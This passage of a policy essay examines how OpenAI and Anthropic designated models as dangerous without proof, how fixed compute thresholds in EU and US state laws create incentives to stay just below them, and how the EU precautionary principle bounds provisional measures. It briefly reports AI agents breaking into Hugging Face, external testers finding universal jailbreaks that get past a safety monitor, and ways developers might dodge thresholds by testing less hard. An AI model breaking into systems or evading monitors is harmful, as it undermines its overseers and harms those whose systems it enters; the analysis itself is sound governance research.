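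OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the decision sound more certain than it was. He called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. Anyone who read only his post would have thought that OpenAI had confirmed the model had this capability. This kind of simplification can make a precautionary designation harder to reverse, because withdrawing it looks like retracting a finding.

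Goldman also describes the restrictions and expense involved in OpenAI's response. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed the full access that would let software developers automate it at scale. It restricted the riskiest security work to vetted users and offered $10 million in credits to people building cyber defences. The monitoring was also imprecise. On deliberately difficult examples, only 37% of the user requests and 24% of the answers flagged by OpenAI's second-stage monitor belonged to the restricted categories. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous exchanges.

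The evidence that the safeguards worked was incomplete too. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past the monitor and found six. OpenAI released the model because it had other layers of protection and planned to fix the weaknesses. But its framework does not allow it to release a High model without adequate safeguards, so OpenAI was relying on them instead of withholding the model. As the earlier example showed, a developer most needs good evidence that safeguards work when it relies on them in this way.

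OpenAI was less cautious about its own employees' use of GPT-5.3-Codex. The company acknowledged that readers could take its framework to require safeguards whenever it used a model with High cyber capability internally, but said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust test for that ability and relied on substitute tests and on monitoring that reviewed the model's work afterwards. OpenAI therefore treated uncertainty about the model as a reason to apply safeguards for customers, but not as enough to make them compulsory inside the company. The difference may reflect OpenAI's view that internal sabotage was unlikely, but restricting its own engineers could also have been expensive.

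### What later evidence showed about Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, in February 2026, an Anthropic adviser who had led the revision of its safety policy wrote that, despite considerable effort since then, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this situation, in which a company cannot make a strong case for either low or high risk, a "grey zone" and expected AI companies to be in it for a long time.

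One reason for the gap is that written tests are a poor substitute for laboratory work. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, Ho and Berg asked whether such tests measured the danger at all (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, 2025). Anthropic considered its own planning trial a much weaker guide than real-world attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

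The best public evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

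The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% without it), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

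Participants often struggled to get accurate help from the models, which frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The planning trial's factor of 2.5 therefore probably overstated how much Opus 4 would have helped a novice in the lab.

However, the trial does not show that Opus 4 was safe. So few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a model might help with. Participants had just four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what newer models and better tools could do.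 One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, but neither had authority over its design.

A rough calculation shows how much the trial's null result should lower a developer's estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer had put the probability of a dangerous capability at 10%, with "dangerous" meaning that the model triples a novice's odds. The trial would miss such an effect 27% of the time and would correctly find no effect about 95% of the time if there was none, so the probability falls to about 3%. If "dangerous" means doubling the odds, it falls only to about 7%. In the running example, with all costs included, the classifier is worthwhile when the probability is above 1.7%, and staged access is worthwhile when it is above 8%. The developer should therefore keep the classifier under either definition and has no reason to add staged access.

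### Whether the companies lifted their safeguards

Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional" and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It does not appear to have removed them, and in a new policy in February 2026 it promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has also kept treating its newer models as High in biology.

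The companies could have taken the trial seriously and still kept their safeguards, because by the time it came out both had released more capable models, and a reassuring result about mid-2025 models did not show that the newer ones were safe. They also adjusted the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its biology classifier for Fable 5. But if a developer always has a newer model that it hasn't yet cleared, safeguards that it can withdraw in principle will be permanent in practice, and it should weigh their drawbacks on that basis.

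### When a designation would have required a pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy attached much heavier consequences to its higher thresholds. If a model could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research, the company would have needed protection against state-level attackers. The policy adviser saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

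He described enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked these capabilities, or that its protections were on track. Declaring a threshold crossed could have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would have brought the public little benefit. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. His account is credible because it concerns his own employer and does not flatter it, but he was also defending a change he had spent a year promoting.

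The cost formula justifies part of what he describes, since a pause needs stronger evidence than a classifier does. But the cost of the response should affect only how high p must be before the developer acts, not the developer's estimate of p. When a policy automatically requires a pause after a finding, the developer can most easily avoid the pause by not making the finding, and outsiders then lose both the pause and reliable information about the model. This problem hardly arises with low-cost safeguards, since a company loses little by admitting that it needs them.

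Anthropic's answer was to remove the consequence. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer implies that the company will pause whenever it cannot keep risk acceptably low. Stronger measures, including security against state-level theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in limited circumstances:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead:** it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
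- **Competitors are equally careful:** all the developers of such models can make that case. Anthropic will delay until its own protection matches theirs.

For novel weapons, the higher of its two chemical and biological tiers, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use. A designation at that level is therefore much less burdensome than it would have been under the old policy. It also provides less protection, and ASL-3 was never meant to stop states that specifically target the company. The company tries to make up for this with public goals for improving safety and regular reports on overall risk.

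Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, were at first unhappy with the change. They argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They came to view the change more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors had weaker ones.

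Their most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more low-cost safeguards regardless of what competitors did, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of capability. A company can object that pausing alone would put it at a competitive disadvantage, but that objection hardly applies to a board vote.

Later events give limited support to the adviser's account. If fear of a pause had discouraged Anthropic from declaring thresholds crossed, it should have become more willing to do so once its policy no longer required a pause. In November it did declare its threshold for AI research met, based on models it expected rather than models it had. But AI had also become much better at research by then, so the change in policy may have made little difference. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September,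 as having reached the lower tier, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. Reaching CB-2 now had fairly mild consequences, so fear of a pause is unlikely to explain that decision.

### The pause over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is the main exception to the pattern. When the company announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Pausing work on a flagship model is far more disruptive than adding a classifier, and OpenAI did it before establishing what the model could do.

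OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, so it may already have thought the capability likely when it ordered the pause. The possible harm was also greater than at the High level, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only the month before. The formula allows a burdensome response when the probability (p) and the possible harm (L) are both large, even if the evidence is incomplete.

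The pause was also limited and easy to end. In the running example, withholding a model for all 24 months of its life costs 100 and prevents harm of 950 if the model is dangerous. If tests will settle the question in one month and the developer can then release the model, withholding it for that month is better than leaving it unprotected when p is above 10.5%. If starting to withhold the model commits the developer to the full 24 months, the developer should wait for the tests unless p is above about 74%. A short pause for testing therefore requires much less evidence than the pause of several years that the Anthropic adviser feared.

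The Astra case is still evidence that companies don't always avoid expensive precautions. So is Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next large training run, which it made after dropping its general commitment to pause. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber that month was less of a departure, because the company had already confirmed that Astra had reached the same level.

### Other reasons for designating early

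Developers may have designated these models for reasons that have little to do with low-cost safeguards. The simplest reason is that the models were becoming more capable. Growing capability explains much of the timing, such as why OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex and not its predecessor. But it does not explain why the companies acted before they had proof, or why OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent when its results resembled those of o3.

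Caution can also be good for a company's reputation. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for designating ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers follow its approach. A designation can also serve as advertising, since it signals to customers that a model is unusually powerful. Both benefits offset some of the downsides of designating a model for the company, so it may act at a lower probability of danger than would be best for society. They don't reduce the burden on biologists and security researchers whose requests the classifier blocks.

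Legal pressure probably mattered less at first, because the frameworks came before the laws that now rely on them, as Williams and Freund point out. These laws give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but can also discourage them from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would create new obligations.

Competition is the hardest explanation to separate from cost, because it is a large part of what makes a pause costly. A company that pauses alone may fall behind, and the adviser thought that some of Anthropic's competitors would see such a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Adding a classifier loses a company little ground, especially if its rivals do the same, and OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent only two months after Anthropic designated Opus 4. Both explanations therefore predict that companies will act early when safeguards are low-cost and be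 reluctant to pause. They would predict different behaviour from a company with a secure lead, which could pause without losing its position. Anthropic has promised to delay in that situation, which would be a good test if the company were willing to say that it was ahead.

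## Fixed thresholds, graduated obligations and staying just below the line

The prospect of costly obligations can influence a developer before anyone has tested its model. If a law imposes those obligations above a fixed threshold, the developer can avoid them by planning a slightly smaller model. The incentive to do so is strongest when crossing the threshold by any amount triggers many new obligations at once, a design called a notch. A law could instead impose small obligations at the threshold and increase them the further a model exceeds it.

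### A lump compared with a gradual rise

Suppose a developer earns 10 for each unit of size above the line, and crossing the line costs 100. A developer that wants 5 extra units would earn 50 and pay 100, so it stops at the line. So does every other developer that wants fewer than 10 extra units. This causes bunching, an excess of models just below the line, with a gap just above it.

If the obligations instead cost 4 for each unit above the line, each extra unit still leaves the developer 6 better off, so no developer has a reason to stop at the line. At 25 extra units, the burden is 100 under either system.

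| Extra units wanted | Gain before obligations | Net gain with a lump of 100 | Net gain at 4 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | −50, so the developer stops at the line | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 25 | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| 50 | 500 | 400 | 300 |

Developers with fewer than 25 extra units have to do less under the gradual system, which is a drawback if the obligations cannot be divided. For example, completing a fifth of a risk assessment is not much use. The gradual system also doesn't remove every reason to hold back, because a developer would still stop if its next unit would earn less than 4.

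A regulator could compromise by splitting the lump into four steps of 25, placed ten units apart. Developers that want fewer than 2.5 units beyond a step would stop at it. The four ranges add up to the same 10 units as before, so if developers' plans are evenly spread, just as many hold back. But each gives up at most 2.5 units instead of 10.

A size threshold is a problem when a developer keeps a model small enough to avoid the obligations but makes it just as capable as a larger one by some other method. Staying below the threshold would make a model a little safer if size determined how dangerous it is.

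### Bunching in payrolls and tax returns

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below that size and a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the laws were as costly to firms as a 2.3% tax on labour. It put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, assuming that wages adjusted only partly. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

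The 3.4% figure has no bearing on AI, since it depends on how French wages behave. The bunching is more relevant, because a fairly modest cost changed the size many firms chose, or at least the size they reported.

*Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) examines income tax in Pakistan, where entering a higher bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income. If the rate rose from 10% to 12.5% at 500,000 rupees, for example, someone earning 500,000 would lose about 12,500 rupees by earning one rupee more. They would have to earn about 14,300 rupees more to break even, so nobody has a financial reason to report an income between those two points.

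Taxpayers bunched sharply below the notches, but most of those whose incomes fell inside such ranges stayed there, perhaps because they did not understand the rules or could not easily change their earnings. Kleven and Waseem concluded that the response would have been far larger without these obstacles. AI developers plan training runs in advance and employ lawyers, so they can probably respond more easily than the average taxpayer.

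### The lines now in law

AI laws mostly set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, though the relationship is loose. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) listed that threshold as still in force in September 2026.

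*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer's duties when a model reaches the line. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the line or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties all take effect together, although developers of general-purpose models below the line have some lighter ones. A developer can contest the presumption through a separate procedure.

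The EU has a second threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. This threshold is also a notch. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could add 1.9 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider, even though that is nearly twice the amount at which the presumption applies to a model built from scratch.

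California, New York and Illinois each use two tests. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The table draws on an unofficial copy of the California law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the amended New York text from the New York State Senate, and a summary of the Illinois law by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

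| Law | Above 10²⁶ operations | Also above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Basic report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
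| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Basic report on each new model | Published safety framework, regular reports on internal use, yearly independent audit |

New York's notch used to be much larger. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed a yearly audit requirement and a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The remaining obligations are mainly disclosure, which is cheap for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped, but it gives developers that newly qualify as large at least 90 days before the requirement applies.

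None of the state duties increases with compute, so a developer that trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations has the same duties as one of similar revenue that uses 10²⁷. The revenue test adds a second tier of duties, and a small company that trains a very large model starts with the lighter ones. In New York the difference between the tiers is larger than it looks, because the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers.

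The graduated obligations are in the frameworks that the laws require. California and New York let a developer define several tiers of dangerous capability, and require it to explain how it matches its safeguards to its test results. The compute threshold in these states only determines which developers must publish a framework, and those developers then designate models as dangerous under their own rules. The EU presumption is closer to a designation because it concerns what the model can do.

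### Ways to stay below a line

A developer could stay below the line by training its model with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a warning by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter that the EU threshold gives companies a reason to optimise their models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. How many would do so depends on how much it costs to cross the line. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs around $100 million. Suppose each extra 1% of compute costs $1 million and is worth $1.5 million to the developer. If crossing the line costs $2 million, only developers that want less than 4% extra compute will stay below it. If crossing costs $50 million, for example because it delays the release, developers that want up to twice the permitted compute will stay below it.

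Besides requiring weaker evidence, low-cost obligations therefore have the advantage that few developers will go out of their way to avoid them.

Another method is to use the compute after training, during inference, when the model is answering requests. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing compute threshold counts inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can typically make up for 100 times less training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that, with 10,000 times more inference, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

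However, the same paper points out that gains from extra inference level off unless researchers put substantial work into extending them, so an older model might waste most of the additional compute. The method is also expensive for a service with millions of users, because the developer pays for inference with every answer but for training only once. It is more practical for a few valuable tasks, such as the developer's own research. To cover such cases, the paper suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that have had additional training to make good use of inference.

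A developer can also reuse an existing model through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one and gains much of its ability. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when they assess models made by distillation and similar techniques. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amendments removed that provision. A company could now train a very large model, keep it for internal use and release a distilled version that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The larger model would still make the company a frontier developer, but the version the public used would apparently not need the report that must accompany each new frontier model.

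Fine-tuning, which is further training on more specialised data, is harder to exploit. California and New York count it together with the original training, and the EU law's explanatory text includes it as well. An earlier US executive order, since revoked, was unclear on this point. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning under that order only when it exceeded 15% of the original compute, so that people making small adjustments would be left alone. They based the figure on a scaling law in which a model's error falls with compute raised to the power of 0.15. The smallest improvement they considered detectable was a 2% fall in error, which takes 14.4% more compute:

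0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Their rule would have created a small notch of its own. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tuned with 14% more would have used 1.026 × 10²⁶ in total, but would still have counted as below the threshold.

Splitting a company does little to avoid the revenue test, because the test counts the revenue of every affiliate under common control. But it uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumps from $400 million to $2 billion keeps the lighter duties until the following January. Companies could also split the training run. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and another takes it over and adds the same amount. The finished model is above the compute threshold, but a frontier developer is defined by the compute that "the person has used", and neither company has used enough. New York partly closes this gap by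 defining a person to include a group "acting in concert", which would probably cover two companies that had planned the split.

A developer can stay below a capability threshold, though not a compute threshold, by testing its model less thoroughly, since weak tests find fewer dangerous abilities. Outsiders would struggle to notice, given the discretion that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' frameworks. The closest thing to direct evidence of this incentive is an Anthropic adviser's account of pressure inside the company not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, though he did not accuse anyone of weakening a test.

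### Whether AI developers bunch below the lines

Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do, not what they have done. No published study appears to show that AI developers keep their models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, or that they shift work to inference or split companies to avoid a law. Developers do distil models and use more inference, but they have ordinary commercial reasons for both, such as lower running costs and better answers.

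There may be little bunching just below the thresholds. The leading developers already publish frameworks and safety reports, so crossing the American thresholds adds fairly little to what they do. They also compete on capability, and a company that stopped at a fixed threshold would fall further behind as its rivals trained larger models. The incentive to stay below is probably strongest for companies some way behind the leaders, particularly in the EU, where the threshold is lower and the duties are more extensive.

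There are also too few models for the methods that economists use on firms and taxpayers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports April 2025 estimates of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations and only two above 10²⁶. Suppose that without a law, a model close to the line would be equally likely to fall on either side. Finding 7 out of 10 such models below the line would be weak evidence that the law had an effect, because chance alone would put at least that many there 17% of the time. Chance would put at least 9 out of 10 there only about 1% of the time.

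A convincing study would need the actual compute of each training run, including fine-tuning. Outsiders usually have to estimate it, and an error of a factor of two could make a model trained with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations appear to have used 1.4 × 10²⁶. With accurate records, researchers could look for an excess of runs just below each line and a gap above it, and check whether the pattern appeared only after the law was announced. They should also check round numbers with no legal significance, in case developers simply prefer round numbers. The most direct evidence would be internal plans showing that a company cut back a larger planned run after learning of the line.

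To find out whether developers move compute to inference instead, researchers would need data on how much each model uses per answer, to see whether models just below a threshold use unusually large amounts. For capability thresholds, an outside laboratory could repeat the developer's tests with more effort. If models that the developer reports as just below a threshold regularly turn out to be above it, while the laboratory confirms the developer's other results, the developer is probably not testing hard enough near the threshold. A single near miss, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic's research threshold, could easily be a coincidence.

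This kind of research should become easier as more models exceed 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of more than 200 by 2030.

### Why lawmakers still draw sharp lines

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value. It regards a useful threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what is measurable. A developer can calculate its compute before training starts, but it learns a model's abilities only by testing the finished model. Developers below the threshold also know that they can proceed without the extra burden, which *Domestic frontier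 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

California has written this preference into its law. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes. It must consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability threshold would do badly on all three criteria.

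A fixed threshold also leaves less to negotiate. If a developer has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, its duties do not depend on how persuasive its lawyers are or how much the regulator wants to avoid a dispute. With a ten-step scale, the two sides can disagree at every step, and a developer that wins a small concession at one step will ask for the same at the next. Regulators with few technical staff would probably lose many of these arguments.

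Gradual obligations also give more developers a reason to misreport. In the worked example, a developer with 25 extra units that reports only 20 saves 20 if the obligations cost 4 a unit. If they instead cost a lump sum of 100, it saves nothing, because both figures are well above the line. The lump sum gives a much stronger motive to the few developers just above the line, who could save the whole 100 by hiding a few units, but a regulator knows where to look for them. Misreporting matters because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves.

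The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that it becomes outdated. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold covers more models every year, and although the Commission can change it, the law contains no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says any threshold for compulsory audits should be changeable. But it is not obvious whether to raise or lower a threshold. Raising it keeps the number of regulated models small, but better training methods and more inference let developers reach a given level of danger with less training compute, which is a reason to lower it. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

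Lawmakers can keep a clear threshold without creating a large jump in compliance costs by attaching only inexpensive duties to it, such as notification and a published framework. They can then place heavier duties at higher thresholds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that the UK set stricter requirements for models trained with more compute. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would vary obligations by developer size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

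Any compute threshold is a poor trigger for the most burdensome measures, such as withholding a model, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. These measures require evidence about the model itself, which again gives companies an incentive to test less hard. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds with a shared method of measurement, so that auditors can compare companies' results. A company could still adopt stricter thresholds, but it could no longer avoid a designation by choosing an easier test than its competitors use.

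## Proportionate and provisional measures under the EU precautionary principle

Food and pesticide regulators acted on incomplete evidence long before anyone regulated AI. In the European Union, they rely on the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before science has established how large a risk is. The principle also limits those measures, much as the case for low-cost safeguards requires.

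The main guide to the EU precautionary principle is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), also called COM(2000) 1. It is guidance, not law, and the Commission wrote it partly to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse for protectionism.

### When a regulator may invoke precaution

The Commission separates the decision to act from the choice of measure. A regulator may invoke precaution only after it has identified a potentially harmful effect and evaluated the available science, and only if that evaluation cannot determine the size of the risk with enough certainty. The evaluation should identify the hazard, the severity of its effects, who is exposed to it, and the overall risk. For an AI model, that would mean identifying the dangerous ability, estimating the harm it could do, and determining who could access it.

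A regulator need not wait for proof of cause and effect before acting. It should also consider the views of a minority of scientists if they are credible and reputable, which matters for AI because experts disagree so widely. But uncertainty doesn't oblige it to act. The European Commission calls deciding what risk is acceptable "eminently political", and the possible responses it lists include funding research, informing the public and doing nothing.

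If the regulator does act, its measures have to meet six conditions.

| Condition | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Fit the measure to the chosen level of protection, without aiming at zero risk, and consider less restrictive measures that protect equally well |
| Non-discrimination | Treat comparable cases alike, wherever the product comes from |
| Consistency | Keep the measure similar in scope to those in comparable areas where the science is complete |
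| Benefits and costs | Compare acting with not acting, in the short and long term, including effects that are not economic |
| Review | Follow the research, and change or end the measure in response |
| Responsibility for evidence | Where appropriate, say who must produce the missing research |

For AI, consistency implies that a developer that cannot rule out a capability should not face heavier safeguards than one that has confirmed it. OpenAI's practice of treating models as High when their capability is uncertain meets this condition, because they get the same High-level safeguards as models with confirmed capability.

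When regulators compare benefits and costs, the Commission wants them to give public health more weight than economic considerations. This has the same effect as counting harm to victims more heavily in the cost formula. In the running example, with all its costs included, the classifier is worthwhile above a probability of 1.7%. If harm counts double, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

### The binding rules for food and trade

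Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, turned much of this guidance into law. If an assessment finds possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, authorities may adopt provisional measures until they have the information for a fuller assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, and authorities must review them within a reasonable time. Great Britain kept these rules after Brexit, and the version in *General Food Law* differs from the EU text mainly in replacing "the Community" with "Great Britain".

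The World Trade Organization has a similar rule in Article 5.7 of its SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Governments normally need sufficient scientific evidence for such measures. Lang (2008) describes Article 5.7 as an exemption for cases in which the evidence is insufficient. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, found four requirements in it:

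- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government that fails any one of these conditions breaks the rule. The last two apply for as long as the measure is in force, so a ban that was lawful at first can become unlawful if the government stops looking for evidence. Japan lost a case this way in 1999. It had required exporters to test their pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit, and had not reviewed that requirement even though the missing information was fairly easy to collect.

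How long it is reasonable to take to gather the evidence depends on how hard it is to get. The European Commission says that a lack of money or a change in political priorities does not excuse a long delay. But it ties a measure's provisional status to scientific progress rather than a fixed time limit, so a measure can lawfully continue as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

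Neither rule requires a numerical probability. In a dispute over growth hormones in beef, the Appellate Body overturned a finding that a risk assessment had to be quantitative and show a minimum degree of risk. An AI regulator could similarly act without an exact value for p, but it would still need some reason to think p was high enough to justify the measure.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

The leading court case began in December 1998, when the EU's Council banned four antibiotics, including virginiamycin and bacitracin zinc, that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that these drugs and related ones would stop working in human medicine. Nobody had proved that this happened. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made bacitracin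 zinc, each asked the court to annul the ban.

The evidence on virginiamycin was mixed. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark banned it first, although Danish doctors did not yet use the related human drugs and Denmark acknowledged in its report that there was no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and wanted figures on how much resistance was spreading from livestock before assessing the risk fully. Denmark then produced a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee said it added nothing new. The Council banned virginiamycin against the committee's advice.

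The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in September 2002. According to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, the judges largely adopted the Commission's principles of two years earlier. They held that a regulator may act on incomplete science but not on "mere conjecture", and that there must be some probability of harm. Both companies had accused the EU of pursuing zero risk. The judges agreed that this was not a legitimate standard but did not think the EU had applied it.

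A regulator may also overrule its scientific advisers, but it must explain why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific quality as theirs. The judges gave weight to the fact that drug resistance is almost irreversible once it has spread, and they accepted that the EU could protect drugs that doctors rarely used at the time. A regulator could make the same argument about publishing a model's weights.

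This minimum of evidence is stricter than the cost formula in that a court would want a scientific basis for the probability of harm. If the possible harm is large enough, the formula can justify a measure at a probability of one in 600,000, even if that figure is a guess. The designations of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4 would probably pass, since both models had done well in at least some of the relevant tests. The designation of ChatGPT agent is less certain to pass, because OpenAI had not designated an earlier model with similar results. But the rule binds only public authorities, so a developer can restrict its own product on a hunch.

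Segnana approves of leaving the final decision to politicians because scientific advisers have no democratic mandate to decide which risks society should accept. His argument doesn't support letting developers decide whether to designate their own models as dangerous, because they have no such mandate either. The same company also tests the model, decides how much risk the public will bear, and earns the revenue.

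### Acting on a whole class of products

The committee never gave an opinion on bacitracin zinc, but the Council banned it because available research indicated that resistance was especially likely to spread in its class of antibiotics. The court accepted this because the EU already knew a good deal about other drugs in the class.

AI developers do something similar when they carry a designation over from one model to the next. The judgment supports this if they have good evidence about the earlier models and the new one is at least as capable, but it would not support a designation based only on a general worry about advanced AI. The WTO's Appellate Body made the same distinction in the hormones case, where it found that studies showing a general cancer risk from hormones did not adequately address the risk from residues in the meat of treated cattle.

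### Two pesticide judgments on one day

In 2012 the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess, within about eight months, four insecticides: three neonicotinoids and fipronil. Bee colonies had died after farmers misused pesticides, and new studies suggested that doses too small to kill bees could stop some from returning to the hive. In 2013 the Commission banned most outdoor uses of the neonicotinoids on around 100 crops, including maize and rapeseed, and restricted fipronil separately.

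The manufacturers sued, and the General Court of the European Union ruled on both sets of restrictions on May 17, 2018. Its press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), explains why the outcomes differed. The court upheld the restrictions on neonicotinoids because the EU had tightened its rules on bees in 2011 and the Commission had shown that the three substances no longer met them. It rejected Bayer and Syngenta's objections to how the Commission had assessed the consequences. Bayer later lost an appeal.

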